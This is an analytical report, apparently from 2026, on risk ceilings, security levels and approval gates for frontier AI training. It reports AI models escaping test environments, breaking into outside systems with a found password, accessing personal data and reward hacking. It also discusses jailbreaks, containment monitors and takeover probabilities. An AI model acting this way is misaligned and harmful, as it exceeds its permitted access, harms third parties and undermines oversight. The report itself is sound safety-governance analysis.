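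Lifland and colleagues worked backwards from what they thought the United States could achieve alone. Their example covers the progression from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They put the chance at around 40 percent if independent assessors limit risk while the country stays ahead of China. Split across three companies, that is roughly 1 percent a month each.

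The limit of 1% a month therefore reflects what a country in a race might manage, and its proposers call it "enormously high". They compare it with the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A risk of 1% a month is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse.

A monthly limit also needs an end date. Three companies, each at exactly 1 percent a month, would reach a total risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. If the regime stretched the period to 30 months, the same limit would allow about 60 percent. With 3x steps, each equal to about ten months of earlier growth, 1 percent a month would mean nearly 10 percent a step.

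### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally risky, and both assumptions can fail.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the method all developers use to control their models has a hidden flaw. If it does, each step has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and otherwise the steps are safe. The first step still carries a 1 percent risk, but ten steps carry 5% × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 4.5 percent, less than half of what the formula gives. Shared errors in the risk estimates can instead make the total higher than expected. Assessors who put the risk of each step at 1 percent when it is really 3 percent will probably make the same mistake at every gate, and the true total over ten steps would be 26 percent.

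If risk grows with capability, the formula greatly underestimates the total. Suppose the first step carries a risk of 0.1 percent and the risk doubles with each step, so that the tenth step carries 51 percent. The total risk over the ten steps is then 72 percent, compared with the estimate of about 1 percent from multiplying the first step's risk by ten. The first seven steps account for only 12 points of the total, so a good record on the early steps would be weak evidence that the later ones are safe.

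Learning between steps can lower the risk of later ones. The economist Li Gan models this effect in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), drawing on the judgments of Lifland and colleagues. In Gan's model, a month of safety research at a company's usual level removes 8.3 percent of the danger from every later AI model. At that rate, ten months of research between steps would cut each step's risk to 42 percent of the previous step's. If the first step carried a 1 percent risk and nothing else changed, the total risk over ten steps would be only about 1.7 percent.

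In practice, capability and safety knowledge would both grow. If capability doubles the risk at each step and research cuts it to 42 percent of that, the risk falls slightly each time and ten steps carry a total risk of about 5 percent. If the research is only half as productive, the risk rises by 30 percent a step and the total is about 36 percent. So the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, matters more than the exact risk of the first step. Gan's figure is only what the group's guesses imply, and it assumes that lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones.

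Gan also separates two dangers that a per-step limit combines. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given ability in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model, regardless of speed. If each step carries a hazard of 0.5 percent and each month of use 0.05 percent, ten steps taken ten months apart carry a total risk of 9.5 percent. With 20 months between steps, the total rises to 14 percent, unless people use the extra time to make the models safer. A certifier should therefore count the risk of the waiting time as well as the training run.

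### Dividing a risk budget

The chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the sum of the individual chances, so a certifier can keep the total risk within a budget by adding up each step's share, even without knowing how the risks are related. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) applies a similar rule to chains of language models that pass difficult questions to the next model. Each model gets a share of an overall error budget, and if all the models keep to their shares, the chain stays within the total.

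The table divides a programme budget of 1 percent among five steps in three ways.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Half of what remains | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.063% | 0.031% | 0.031% |
| Little at first, more later | 0.008% | 0.056% | 0.152% | 0.296% | 0.488% | 0 |

Equal shares of the risk budget are easy to explain but require a fixed number of steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that, for AI systems that work through a task in stages, equal shares give the best guaranteed chance of getting every stage right. It adds that giving harder stages more of the budget may work better in practice.

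Halving the allowed risk at each step never uses up the total risk budget, so it suits a programme of unknown length. It also requires more safety as the models become more dangerous. But the tenth step would be allowed a risk of only about 1 in 100,000, which no developer could demonstrate, so in effect the programme would stop after a few steps.

The third rule copies a method from medical trials. Researchers who check their data five times, each time with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, have about a 14 percent chance of seeing a false effect at some point. To avoid this increase, they fix the total risk at 5 percent and decide in advance how much to allow at each check, often very little early on. Applied to gates, this method would leave most of the allowed risk for the later steps, where the risk is probably highest, but it would also give the most dangerous models the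 most generous limit.

Dividing the risk budget equally among the steps of a short, fixed programme seems the best starting point, because it does not require forecasting which step will be hardest. Unused shares should lapse. Otherwise a developer could gain room for a risky later step by submitting a low estimate for an early one. When the budget runs out, the programme should stop until governments openly agree on a new budget.

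The certifier can also divide its own chance of error among the gates in this way. If it accepts a 5 percent chance of passing a model just over the limit, ten such models in a row would give a 40 percent chance of at least one wrongful approval. To keep that chance to 5 percent, the certifier would need 99.5 percent confidence at each gate. Supporting a failure rate below 1 percent would then take about 530 trials without a failure, instead of 300. The certifier can't count on earlier results to reduce that number, because each gate concerns a new model, whereas the data in a medical trial accumulate on one question.

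### Tolerances in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used numerical limits on risk for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews several of them. UK nuclear regulators use two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one is broadly acceptable. Between the two, many industries apply the principle of ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

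A TIME article written while Trump was president-elect proposed a similar limit for AI. Under its suggested treaty, developers would have to show a regulator that the risk of losing control of a model was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, a figure taken from nuclear reactors.

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation, failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
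| UK nuclear power, death of a member of the public, unacceptable | above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| UK nuclear power, same risk, broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million per plant-year |
| AI, loss of control, as proposed in TIME | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| AI, existential risk per company, example by Lifland and colleagues | about 1 in 9 a year |

The two AI proposals differ by a factor of more than 5,000. The TIME figure comes from a mature industry with recorded accidents, and the other comes from a forecast of a race.

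Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Limits for large accidents vary widely, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year for an accident that kills 1,000 people. An AI catastrophe could be much larger than any accident these limits cover, so the certifier would have to go beyond the precedents.

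Which hazards a risk limit covers, and over what period, matters as much as the number. American launch regulators once limited each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million, then merged them into one limit of 100 in a million. That kept the total about the same but let operators trade one hazard against another. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies, but note that someone making a biological weapon could need several years, so the harm would fall outside that period. For a gate, the period should last as long as anyone might use the model, including anyone who steals it.

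AI companies mostly set limits on capability and leave the acceptable probability of harm unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores one company's framework zero for quantifying its risk tolerance, because the framework refers only to "severe harm". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many organisations assess marginal risk, the increase over a baseline, but choose different baselines. Small increases compound if the baseline moves with each step. If each step may raise a risk by 10 percent over the previous model's level, ten steps can multiply it by 2.6. A certifier should therefore measure every step against the same baseline, such as the risk at the time of the halt.

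Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition does not set an acceptable probability for such an event.

Anterola and colleagues want to express company thresholds as expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year times the chance that one succeeds times the damage per success. If AI raised the number of attacks from 1,000 to 2,000 a year and the success rate from 1 to 1.5 percent, with damage of $2 million per success, expected harm would rise from $20 million to $60 million a year. They found enough evidence to build a model for cyberattacks, although its inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. They found too little evidence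 to support any number for biological weapons.

### What a per-step limit leaves out

A limit on the risk of proceeding does not account for the risk of waiting. Suppose a step carries a 1.2 percent risk but would prevent a 2 percent risk from a reckless rival. A 1 percent limit would block the step and leave the world less safe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which faster development lowers total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself dangerous.

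Lifland and colleagues try to allow for rivals by making the limit adjustable. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and they would relax the limit if China accelerated. That is a reasonable policy for one country, but it makes a safety limit depend on what competitors do. The case for relaxing the limit because of rivals would be much weaker at an international gate with few outsiders.

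Gan shows how a risk limit and a deadline can conflict. In his scenario, the strongest model would carry 57 times the permitted risk without safety research, so researchers would have to halve its danger almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus the 12-month lead over the rival. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no rule can satisfy both the limit and the deadline.

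He proposes that the company spend a year using all its compute for safety research, then follow its original development path a year late. Its compute would have quadrupled by then, so development would take an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest could still be used for safety research. In the scenario, the risk falls from 75 to 8 percent, even if research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed. Customers would get no service for 30 months, which would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. For a ladder, this suggests waiting a long time before the first step, while models are still relatively safe.

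Forgone benefits are harder to weigh. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates the one-off risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept for AI that raises economic growth to 30 percent a year. The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With moderately high risk aversion, the planner would accept a risk of up to 0.28 percent. The limit rises to about 45 percent with lower but still plausible risk aversion, and falls to about 1 in 90,000 with high risk aversion.

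A company running a risk of 1 percent a month would use up the 0.28 percent in under nine days. Even 0.28 percent is probably too high for a gate, because the planner is choosing between powerful AI and never having it, while a refusal at a gate only delays it. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) quotes Beth Barnes, the head of METR, who expects the world to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner is not worth a risk of 1 percent or more of destroying civilisation.

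### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

This arithmetic needs a value for p, and many critics think there is none worth using. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* quotes the computing professor Hussein Abbass, who calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". *We're all going to die?* explains the objection using the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because there have been many, but there are no past AI takeovers to base an estimate on. A percentage for AI takeover therefore expresses someone's confidence and should not be treated like the odds in a lottery.

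The estimates vary widely. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent, and a forecasting group that gives 25 percent for a takeover by 2100. Lifland and colleagues use 75 percent for development at full speed. These estimates answer different questions, but assessors at a gate would also disagree. Lifland and colleagues would take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. Suppose three assessors give 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The ordinary average is 3.7 percent, which fails a 1 percent limit, while the median is 1 percent, exactly on the limit. Because the choice of average would decide the case, the certifier would have to make that choice before anyone submitted an estimate.

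Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how scientists dealt with the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Using physics they understood, Hans Bethe and others ruled this out by calculating that the reaction would lose energy faster than it could release it, and the first test went ahead. An inability argument can similarly rule out harm from a sufficiently weak model without estimating a probability, but this doesn't work for stronger models.

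Koessler and colleagues accept much of the criticism but still want numerical risk limits. They recommend using the limits to help set capability thresholds in advance, then relying mainly on those thresholds. Because everyone would know the limit before seeing a model's results, a company could not decide afterwards that its risk was acceptable. The company could still estimate its risk too low, so they suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and a third how much it helps with releasing it.

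A gate could sensibly use the risk budget to set the capability ceiling, with a wide margin for errors in p, and use measured capability to decide each application. If assessors disagree by a factor of 100, the certifier should set the ceiling using the highest estimate that a competent assessor can defend, because the developer has the burden of proof.

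## Which protections must be ready before training starts?

Any estimate of a step's risk assumes that the developer keeps control of the new model. The model could be stolen or escape long before the first customer uses it, so the developer has to finish its protections, the fourth part of the gate file, earlier than companies have usually planned. When Anthropic updated its policy in 2025, for example, it promised new protections for a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" make chemical or biological weapons. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company would start introducing them before rolling out the technology. The rollout could come months after the model first existed.

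### Why weight security comes first

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the parameters that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The weights are worth stealing before training ends. Developers save copies during a run so that they can restart after a hardware failure. A third of the way through a run of 3C, the model has already had as much computation as the best approved model. Later copies are probably more capable than anything the certifier has examined, although they lack the final fine-tuning. A copy stolen four fifths of the way through would have had 2.4C of training.

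The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy them out of the building in about 13 minutes, while one limited to 1 megabit per second would need about three months. A pretraining cluster has little reason to send data out, so a strict limit barely interferes with the developer's work. The limit is harder to keep when the same machines serve customers, because they also have to send out the model's answers.

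### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They describe 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and define five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. The figures below for people, time and budgets are their rough illustrations.

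| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
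| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company can reach the lower levels by carefully applying known methods, such as keeping the weights on a few monitored machines, giving few employees access and paying outsiders to attack its systems. The upper levels need protections that take years to build, such as fully isolated networks, AI chips that keep the weights encrypted while they compute, and a supply chain that nobody has tampered with. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

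These long projects have to start well before the gate that requires them. At the earlier pace of 4x a year, compute would grow by almost four 3x steps during three years of construction, so a developer that needed the finished project at the fourth gate would have to start building before the first.

The required security level should depend on what a thief could do with the model. Criminals might be the main concern for a model that writes good phishing emails, but foreign intelligence services would want one that finds unknown flaws in hardened systems. Since OpenAI has classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, level 4 would be a reasonable requirement even at the first gate. At a lower level, the developer would have to assume that a state could steal the model, which would require a wider safety margin.

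### What companies say about their security

The companies' own statements do not make clear whether any of them could meet level 4. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend level 2 for models that help substantially with biological or cyber attacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were for the whole field and do not show which protections the company had built.

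Anthropic uses its own scale and activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, the security part of ASL-3 was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, among others, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company. This level of security is roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3.

Outside checks of weight security are scarce. Anthropic's August Risk Report covers weight security, sandboxing during training and a review before internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, could have asked for an external review of Anthropic's report but had not done so. METR spent more than two months inside Anthropic in the autumn, but its published findings were about how fast the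 company's models were improving.

Amodei suggests that outside auditors simulate cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their model weights (*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, Deutscher, 2026). This would suit an approval gate better than a list of measures, since a company can have every measure on the list and still be vulnerable.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

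Anthropic is the clearest example of a company delaying training until its protections are ready. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

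Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists what the company has been doing:

- It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithms.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It is replacing outside software with its own code, which removes one route for attackers.
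- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, reports that the most sensitive models must now be both trained and run on the restricted clusters. This measure is the most relevant to an approval gate because it has to be in place before the first copy of the weights exists.

The figure of 18,000 is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain, though Amodei called it representative of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. A certifier could estimate how many remain by having two teams search the same system separately. If one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 60 appear on both lists, the second team caught 60 percent of the first team's flaws. If it also caught 60 percent of all flaws, there are about 133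 in total. The two teams together have found 120, which leaves about 13. The true number is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

Much of Anthropic's work, including smaller-scale internal research, continued during the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted this research will make up some of the lost time, which is why Lifland expects the delay to set back dangerous capabilities by only days. The delay still succeeds as a security measure if the weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November.

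Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the protections will be ready. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the reason given in the filing for the delay was protection against theft of model weights and intellectual property.

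Anthropic says it will wait longer if it is dissatisfied in January. At a gate, the certifier would need to know beforehand what result would count as satisfactory. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale in the summer, when it moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set security exit criteria.

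### OpenAI's hold on Astra

OpenAI faced the problem after its model already existed. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that the company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements.

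The hold applied only to particular activities, so work that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI kept benchmarking Astra, which was necessary to learn whether the model was Critical. On 18 August it also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Its largest run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

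A hold on individual activities is less disruptive than stopping everything, and it gives each team a reason to bring its work up to standard. But the hold came late, as Astra's weights had existed under the weaker controls for some time before anyone knew how capable the model was. A gate would avoid this by setting the required security level from a forecast of the new model's abilities, with a margin for error. If the model turned out weaker than expected, the developer would have spent too much on security, which is better than protecting a capable model too weakly.

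Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the research group Palisade Research, thought OpenAI should have paused work on Astra earlier, after a July incident involving other models (Techlusive, *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

### When a test reaches the real world

In that incident, OpenAI models got out onto the internet during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had released the models or asked them to attack Hugging Face.

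Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three companies during testing, and Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported similar incidents. Anthropic later wrote in its prospectus that, in tests with an outside partner, an error had left the environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable web access. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and gained administrator access to another organisation's system. It then changed settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

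The safety case for a 3x step relied on a sealed cluster and an estimate of how often a model could break out of it. In the Anthropic cases the environment was open from the start, so repeated failed attacks on a correctly built sandbox would not have revealed the danger. Setup errors like this are likely when there are many environments. If a developer sets up 200 and each has a 1 percent chance of being connected to the outside by mistake, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is connected. The simplest defence is an automatic check that tries to reach an outside address from each environment and prevents the model from starting if it succeeds.

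Containment should also be ready before training because models practise tasks in such environments during reinforcement learning, often with the ability to run code. According to Fortune (2026), both companies named these environments as a source of the problem because they can encourage reward hacking. If a developer left containment until final testing, the model would already have attempted thousands of these tasks without it.

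After the July incident, OpenAI immediately paused certain research in which models could run code or access the internet. It soon restored a more limited system and reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. It also introduced monitoring meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if they could not resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar tool, hardened its sandboxes and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

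An alert of this kind would have ended even the 10-hour session early if the monitor had recognised the activity as suspicious. But the monitor could miss it, because an agent that logs in with a valid password can look like an employee. These measures were probably not enough either. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* mentions that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for more safety and security work, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

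### Safeguards for the people who will use the model

Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with a model that the developer still controls. Developers usually combine several kinds. Classifiers are smaller models that screen requests and answers and block those that seem to involve, for example, making a weapon. Access limits reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers, which also allows a developer to release a model to defenders first. Developers also monitor for patterns across many requests, so that staff can investigate and close accounts.

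Testers measure classifiers by the share of harmful requests they miss and the share of harmless requests they wrongly flag. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier misses 1 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. The classifier would catch 99 of the 100 harmful requests, but it would also flag about 50,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 500 would be correct. Staff could not read them all, so the company would need a second, more careful check and time to adjust it on real traffic.

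The 1 percent miss rate holds only for the kind of request in the test. Testers therefore also search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, and record how long it takes to find one that works for many different requests. An attacker who has such a prompt may get through every time. Access limits and monitoring need their own tests, for example with invented customers who apply for access under false names or spread a harmful project over several accounts. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, an unauthorised group gained access to it the day the company announced it, according to Tech Trenches.

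These safeguards should be ready before training starts, even though customers will not see the model for months. Staff may start using the model as soon as training ends, and every week that a finished model sits unused costs the company money. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has put off the general release of some of its models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve. This was the cautious choice, but Anthropic is now paying for models it cannot fully sell, and a less patient competitor in the same position might release its models without waiting.

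Having protections ready also makes it easier to be cautious when the evidence is unclear. CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk* reported that Anthropic switched on ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The company could do so only because it had built the protections in advance.

Promises to prepare for the next level have been harder to keep. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had dropped this commitment. Anthropic replied that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these lacked the detailed warning tests it had originally promised. A gate could prevent this by requiring developers to define the next level's protections before they take the current step.

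Nobody can fully test a model's safeguards before the model exists. A classifier trained on the answers of a model at C may fail to recognise a new kind of harmful answer from a model at 3C, and the stronger model may be better at helping people find jailbreaks. The certifier could therefore split the requirement into three stages.

| Moment | Protections that must work | What the developer shows |
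|---|---|---|
| Before training at 3C | Weight security, sealed environments, live monitoring, safeguards that work on the model at C | Results of simulated theft, automatic connection checks, staged alerts, classifier and jailbreak tests |
| Before staff use the new model | Limits on what it can reach, monitoring of staff use | The same attacks, repeated with the new model |
| Before customers use it | Classifiers, access limits and account monitoring adapted to the new model | New jailbreak tests and staged misuse |

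A developer that promised not to release the new model could postpone the customer safeguards until it wanted a release. The certifier would then need to be able to enforce that promise after training.

### Do security rules favour the largest companies?

Strong security has a large fixed cost. Suppose protecting a training run costs $50 million, whatever the run's size. By Heim and Koessler's estimates, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so security would add 71 percent to the cost. For a company training with ten times the compute, it would add 7 percent. The same security requirement would therefore be a much heavier burden on the smaller company.

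Critics suspect this is intentional. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it sought rules to protect itself from competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere. But sincere people can support rules that hurt their rivals, so the effect on competition matters more than the motive.

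Amodei responds that the law should apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This protects universities and small firms, which would never reach a compute gate anyway, but it does not help a company trying to catch up. Tech Trenches objects that such a company would bear the same overhead with a fraction of the money.

The damage from a theft depends on the stolen model, not on its owner's budget. If the certifier let smaller companies meet a lower standard, thieves would target them, and the expensive security elsewhere would be largely wasted. Governments or cloud companies could instead build certified clusters and rent them to any developer that qualified, which would spread the fixed cost. Five companies sharing a $50 million facility equally would pay $10 million each. The drawback is that one building would hold several companies' weights, making it a more valuable target,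 so it might need a higher RAND level than any of them would need alone.

A gate that required weight security would in effect forbid developers to publish any model trained under it, because anyone can copy published weights. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies ever having wanted to ban open models. To allow for such models, a certifier could let a developer apply to publish after training if adversarial fine-tuning showed that the finished model remained below the capability ceiling. The developer would still have to protect the weights until the certifier approved publication.

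## Should automated AI research be a ceiling that no step may cross?

Strong protections against theft do not limit how the developer uses a new model, and the developer may use it to build a better one. While skill in biology or hacking becomes dangerous when someone misuses it, skill in AI research makes every other ability grow faster, and this happens between approval gates, after the certifier has finished its work.

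### Why a compute limit stops working

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how large the effect could be. Suppose a company's algorithms improve fast enough to halve the compute needed for a given performance every year. If AI triples that pace, the compute needed halves three times in a year, and the same chips can then train a model with 8x the effective compute. That is almost two 3x steps on the ladder, with no change in the permitted number of operations. With the faster estimate of one halving every 8.4 months, a tripled pace gives about 20x in a year, or 2.7 steps.

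Improvements made after training would speed up too. Forethought expects prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning to improve three times as fast. If they normally add 3x a year, as Anthropic once informally estimated, they would then add 27x a year. The earlier worked example of a safety margin allowed only 5x for later elicitation.

Faster algorithms also weaken two brakes on competition between companies. A company now often has to wait for new chips or investment, and its rivals can roughly judge its progress from the chips it owns. If software improved very quickly, a company could pull far ahead on the same chips, and its rivals might cut corners because they feared it already had.

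Forethought treats AI as very dangerous once it makes software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. It recommends pausing at 2x unless the company already has strong protections. Progress counts as 2x if three years' worth at the 2020–23 pace happens in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. Measurements are repeated every two months. The long window helps avoid mistaking a lucky streak for a real speedup. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough.

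A separate test guards against a sudden jump. The company gives its model a set of AI research tasks, perhaps ten, and pauses if it can do about half of them alone. To continue past either warning, the company would need:

- security that can withstand both a well-resourced state and the company's own best AIs;
- alignment, confinement and monitoring good enough to stop a misaligned model from corrupting the training of its successors;
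- an outside organisation that signs off on major decisions, including any decision to speed up.

### What the companies' thresholds require

Three large developers include AI research in their safety policies. The table gives shortened wording from the 2024 and 2025 policies.

| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Stronger security, plus a case that misalignment risks are acceptable |
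| OpenAI, 2025 | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Strong security at the lower level; a halt to development at the higher one until OpenAI has set standards for safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example 2x | Fully automates any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Security at RAND's level 3, then level 4 |

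OpenAI's higher threshold comes closest to a hard ceiling, since it stops development. But its speed criterion could trigger too late. At five times the normal pace, three months bring 15 months of progress. If algorithms normally halve the compute needed every 8.4 months, effective compute would grow about 3.4x, more than a full step on the ladder, before the company had confirmed the acceleration.

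Anthropic's response has become less definite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the 2026 version as a plan with little in it that would bind the company. He thinks the most important parts are regular risk reports, a safety roadmap, and points at which senior executives, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a big advance in capability. Anthropic also updated its threshold for AI research in August.

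In September Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low for Mythos 5.1. It found that the model was well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research matched existing trends. In November the company concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the AI research threshold either, a conclusion Mowshowitz strongly disputes. As of early October 2026, no developer was known to have declared that a model had crossed such a threshold.

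A certifier should not accept such a judgement without checking it. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and found its case inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

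### How close the developers are

The developers' own measures show rapid growth, though they measure different things.

| Measure | Result in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
| Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic used its own models for the ratings |
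| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | 4x in March, about 12x in October | Self-reports, informal in October |
| Progress on Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9x the earlier rate | Covers tasks that are easy to check |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Reached in September | OpenAI's own definition and measurements |

OpenAI defines its intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds somewhat weaker than the mid-career engineer in its safety policy. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

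The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the present speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster.

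METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than the overall 1.9x. According to Anthropic's estimate for 2018–2024, software supplied about 60 percent of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, and extra computation supplied the other 40 percent. If compute keeps growing at its old rate while total progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, software progress is running at

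(1.9 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 2.5 times its old rate.

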